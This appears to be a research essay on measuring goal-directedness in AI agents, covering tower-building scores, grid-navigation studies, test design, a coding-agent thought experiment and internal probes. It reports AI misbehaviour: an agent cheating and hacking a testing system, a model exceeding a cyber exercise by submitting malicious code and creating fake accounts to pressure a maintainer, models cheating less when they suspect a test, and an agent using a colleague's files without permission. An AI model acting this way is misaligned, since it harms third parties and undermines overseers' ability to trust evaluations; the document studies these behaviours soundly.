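Suppose random towers average 15 cm, as they do when two blocks are each equally likely to be any height from 5 to 10 cm. A strong builder could reach 18 cm but builds only 17. A weak builder can reach only 16 cm and builds 16. Their scores are

$$\text{strong builder: }\frac{17-15}{18-15}=\frac{2}{3}\qquad\text{weak builder: }\frac{16-15}{16-15}=1$$

The strong builder can build a taller tower, but the weak builder is more goal-directed by this measure, which adjusts for ability. MEG, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, does not make this adjustment.

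The result depends heavily on the estimate of ability. If the weak builder could really reach 16.5 cm, its score would also be 0.67. The same half-centimetre error would lower the strong builder's score only from 0.67 to 0.57, because the height difference between its best tower and a random one is larger. With three blocks, the best two-block tower is on average only 1.25 cm taller than a random one, and with five blocks the difference is 2.5 cm. This may partly explain why encouragement had a clearer effect with five blocks.

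Everitt and colleagues assume that a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a large task. If a model were equally careless on both, the test would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. Better elicitation on the subtasks would reduce this error. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise bad planning could be mistaken for a lack of effort. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a reminder that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

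As with MEG, a thermostat would probably get the maximum score for keeping a room warm, so evaluators would still need to add an intervention like the one Kenton and colleagues describe.

### Later tests on a grid

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a direct rerun with current ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

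The closest later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examines one open model, gpt-oss-20b, which moves step by step towards a goal on a text grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance.

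The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. On another grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on a matching grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). An evaluator who had tried only the locked door would have seen the agent use keys as a means to an end and missed its tendency to collect useless ones.

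Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested the same model on a similar grid and distinguished three possible causes of a bad move: the agent may be wrong about its situation, prefer the wrong outcome, or fail to act on information and preferences that would have led to a good move. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it had correctly answered a separate question about whether that direction was blocked. These cases resemble the unused abilities in the block tasks, since the model had the information but did not use it.

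### A test for each property

The five tests below are a reasonable starting point for a new system:

| Property | Test | Evidence for the property | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best-effort elicitation: good prompts, suitable tools and enough time | Reliable success under at least one set of conditions | Treating a refusal or a careless attempt as inability |
| Generality | Families of tasks that the developers did not prepare for | The same level of performance in many families | Counting variations of one task as different tasks |
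| Autonomy | A log of every human intervention and of the system's permissions | Long periods of acceptable work that nobody steered, approved or corrected | Counting only what the user does |
| Agency | Blocked routes and changed payoffs | A new route to the same outcome, and a new course when the payoff moves | Mistaking a reliable routine for the pursuit of an outcome |
| Wants | Different, missing or contrary instructions in many settings | A goal that persists without instructions or against them | Mistaking a habit or an earlier instruction for a goal |

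Each test works only if the evaluator keeps the other conditions the same. For example, if a system gets new tools when its usual route closes, its success may come from the tools.

Many published metrics combine properties that the table separates. Lassiter and Bent describe a standard navigation score that divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's route. An agent that takes 40 steps to reach a destination 20 steps away scores 0.5, whether it got lost or went to look at something else. Their survey also includes the Tool Dexterity Index, which subtracts half a point whenever an agent ignores a better tool. The agent may not know how to use that tool, or it may know how but not make the effort. An evaluator could find out which by testing the agent with only that tool, as Everitt and colleagues did when they tested measuring on its own.

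*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) proposes a test that seems to bear on both autonomy and wants. The evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. Across seven scales from 0 to 5, Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 2.29 while working for a user but 0.57 when idle, and its idle score came entirely from schedules that users had set. Of six systems, only Airi, a companion program, passed. Presgraves built Airi and did all the scoring, so someone else should repeat the assessment.

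Even a reliable pass would be weak evidence of a want. A program could start itself, combine random memories into a poem and stop again without pursuing anything. A person who wants to finish a novel still wants to while asleep. To identify a want, the evaluator has to find out the activity's purpose, for instance by making the current method useless and seeing whether the system finds another.

We could also ask the system what it wants. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) has models rate their motivation for a task, then compares the ratings with which tasks they choose, how much effort they make and how well they perform. The comparison is needed because, on the role-play view, the ratings might describe only a character the model is playing.

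### A coding agent that keeps going

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to update the software library that an online shop uses to take payments. The server that distributes the library refuses the connection. The agent searches the machine, finds a copy in a colleague's project and installs that instead. It got past an obstacle to reach an outcome, but there are at least seven explanations for why it did so. Each predicts something different when the engineer makes a particular change:

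| Explanation | What the engineer changes | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold told it to continue | Removes the instruction to keep going until the tests pass | It reports the failure and stops |
| It has a fixed routine for failed downloads | Adds a note that the colleague's copy is broken | It installs the copy anyway |
| It is carrying out the user's task | Cancels the update after the download fails | It stops |
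| It is trying to pass the tests | Adds a version that passes the tests but, according to its documentation, can't take payments | It installs that version |
| It thought it was allowed to use the files | States that the colleague's project is off limits | It leaves the project alone |
| It thought the situation was only a test | Varies the signs of a test and of real use | It takes the files more often when it sees signs of a test |
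| It has a goal of its own that the update serves | Cancels the update and assigns unrelated work for several days | It returns to the update unasked |

More than one explanation may be true. An agent might be carrying out the user's task and also think that the files were free to use. So the engineer should change one thing at a time and run each version often enough to compare rates, since the same agent may act differently from run to run. Checking whether the agent returns to the update makes sense only if it keeps a memory between sessions, because without one it couldn't return even if it had that goal.

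The agent's written reasoning may help, but it is an incomplete record of the decision. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In a typical decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens. Some of the later reasoning may therefore be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

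In one case, AISI staff accidentally made a hacking exercise impossible to solve. The AI agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the model also had access to the real internet. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

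One explanation is that Mythos 5 thought these people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated copies of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

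So a mistaken belief can't easily explain all of the attacks. But the model may have known about the harm and not thought about it until asked directly. Researchers could test this by asking about harm early in a run and then letting the model continue. If it had overlooked the harm, the attacks should become much rarer.

### When the agent suspects a test

Test awareness makes all such experiments harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered 96% of the time that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Researchers can still compare two versions of a task when the model is suspicious in both, but the comparison may not hold for ordinary work, where the model might think nobody is checking.

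peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect by changing a single line. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and the added line told them that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%.

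peralice calls this work very tentative, and the added line may have had two effects. It revealed a test, but by mentioning behaviour it may also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome. A control line could give the same hint without mentioning a test, perhaps by telling the model that a customer will read the code closely. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the cheating rate of 4.1% that Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.2, since the model may have recognised some of those scenarios as tests.

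Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it had been told about a benchmark, but Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify attacking people. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will always behave worse in real use than in a test, or correct their results by a fixed amount.

Anthropic has tried to find out how often its models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its suspicion that it was being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company published little about which way those choices changed or by how much, which outsiders need to know to adjust the test results.

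The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training or from greater awareness of evaluations. If it comes from training, the good behaviour should continue when researchers remove the signs of a test, but this is hard to check with a model that almost always suspects one.

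### Goals that training has added

Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers also train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be consistently pursuing brevity. Similarly, a person might stop tidying a room because they also want to rest.

An evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by adding a command that takes ten measurements at once. A model that was saving words would have a good reason to use it and would then build better towers, while a model that wasn't trying to build a tall tower would have no particular reason to switch to it.

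The agent's movement towards the useless key may be another effect of training. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In the grid without a door, 75% of the agent's wrong moves went towards the key, but perhaps half would have done so by chance. Testing the agent with the key at increasing distances would be more informative. We would have better reason to say it had a goal if it walked ten extra steps to get the key than if it picked the key up only when it was nearby.

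A goal from training may also conflict with the assigned one. Højmark and colleagues, for example, found that a model increasingly favoured its grader. Developers add other goals deliberately. Many train models to refuse to help make weapons. This refusal persists across contexts and against users' instructions, so it would count as a want under a simple version of the test for wants. But the model may have learned only a rule about its own answers, in which case it would refuse and do nothing more. If it had a goal of preventing people from making weapons, we would expect it to take other steps as well when it had the chance, such as warning someone.

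### Looking for goals inside the model

Because behaviour is often ambiguous, some researchers look for goals in a model's internal activity. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the idea that a goal-directed system's behaviour is close to optimal for some reward. It focuses particularly on sparse rewards, which come in only a few situations and so require a system to look further ahead.

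Researchers extended this to language models by training versions of the open model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Training used the model's errors on every token of a text for the dense version, but only the error on one randomly chosen token for the sparse version. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their internal activity, and tested it on models trained on other mathematics problems. The classifier still rated the one-token models most likely to be sparse and the dense models least likely, with models trained on ten tokens in between.

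Xu and Rivera call this evidence preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems really are goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the method treats sparse training as if it were goal-directedness. The objection is serious because a model that learns from one token per text also gets much less training, so the classifier may be detecting only how much training changed the model. Also, neither version of the model has to find a new way to reach an outcome when the usual one fails. A better test would train several models equally sparsely, block their usual routes on some task, and check whether the classifier's ratings predict which models adapt.

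A probe is easier to check when it looks for something with a known answer. In the grid experiments with gpt-oss-20b, researchers used probes to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activity, and got roughly 70% of the squares right. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Many of its failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

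Some of those matches would happen by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The probe also makes mistakes. Overall, about 87% of the agent's moves were right for the real grid but only 82.5% for the reconstructed one, although the reconstruction was meant to show the grid as the agent represented it.

A probe can also find information that plays little part in a decision. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity to move the agent or its goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Okcu and colleagues also had limited success with such edits, but when they transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, the model's next move followed the transplanted text.

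Preferences were harder to recover than beliefs. Okcu and colleagues used the agent's moves to infer how much it valued each position. Even after the agent had finished reasoning, these values predicted only 45.2% of its moves in new cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Researchers would need to change a pattern inside a model and see the agent start pursuing something else before calling that pattern the model's goal.
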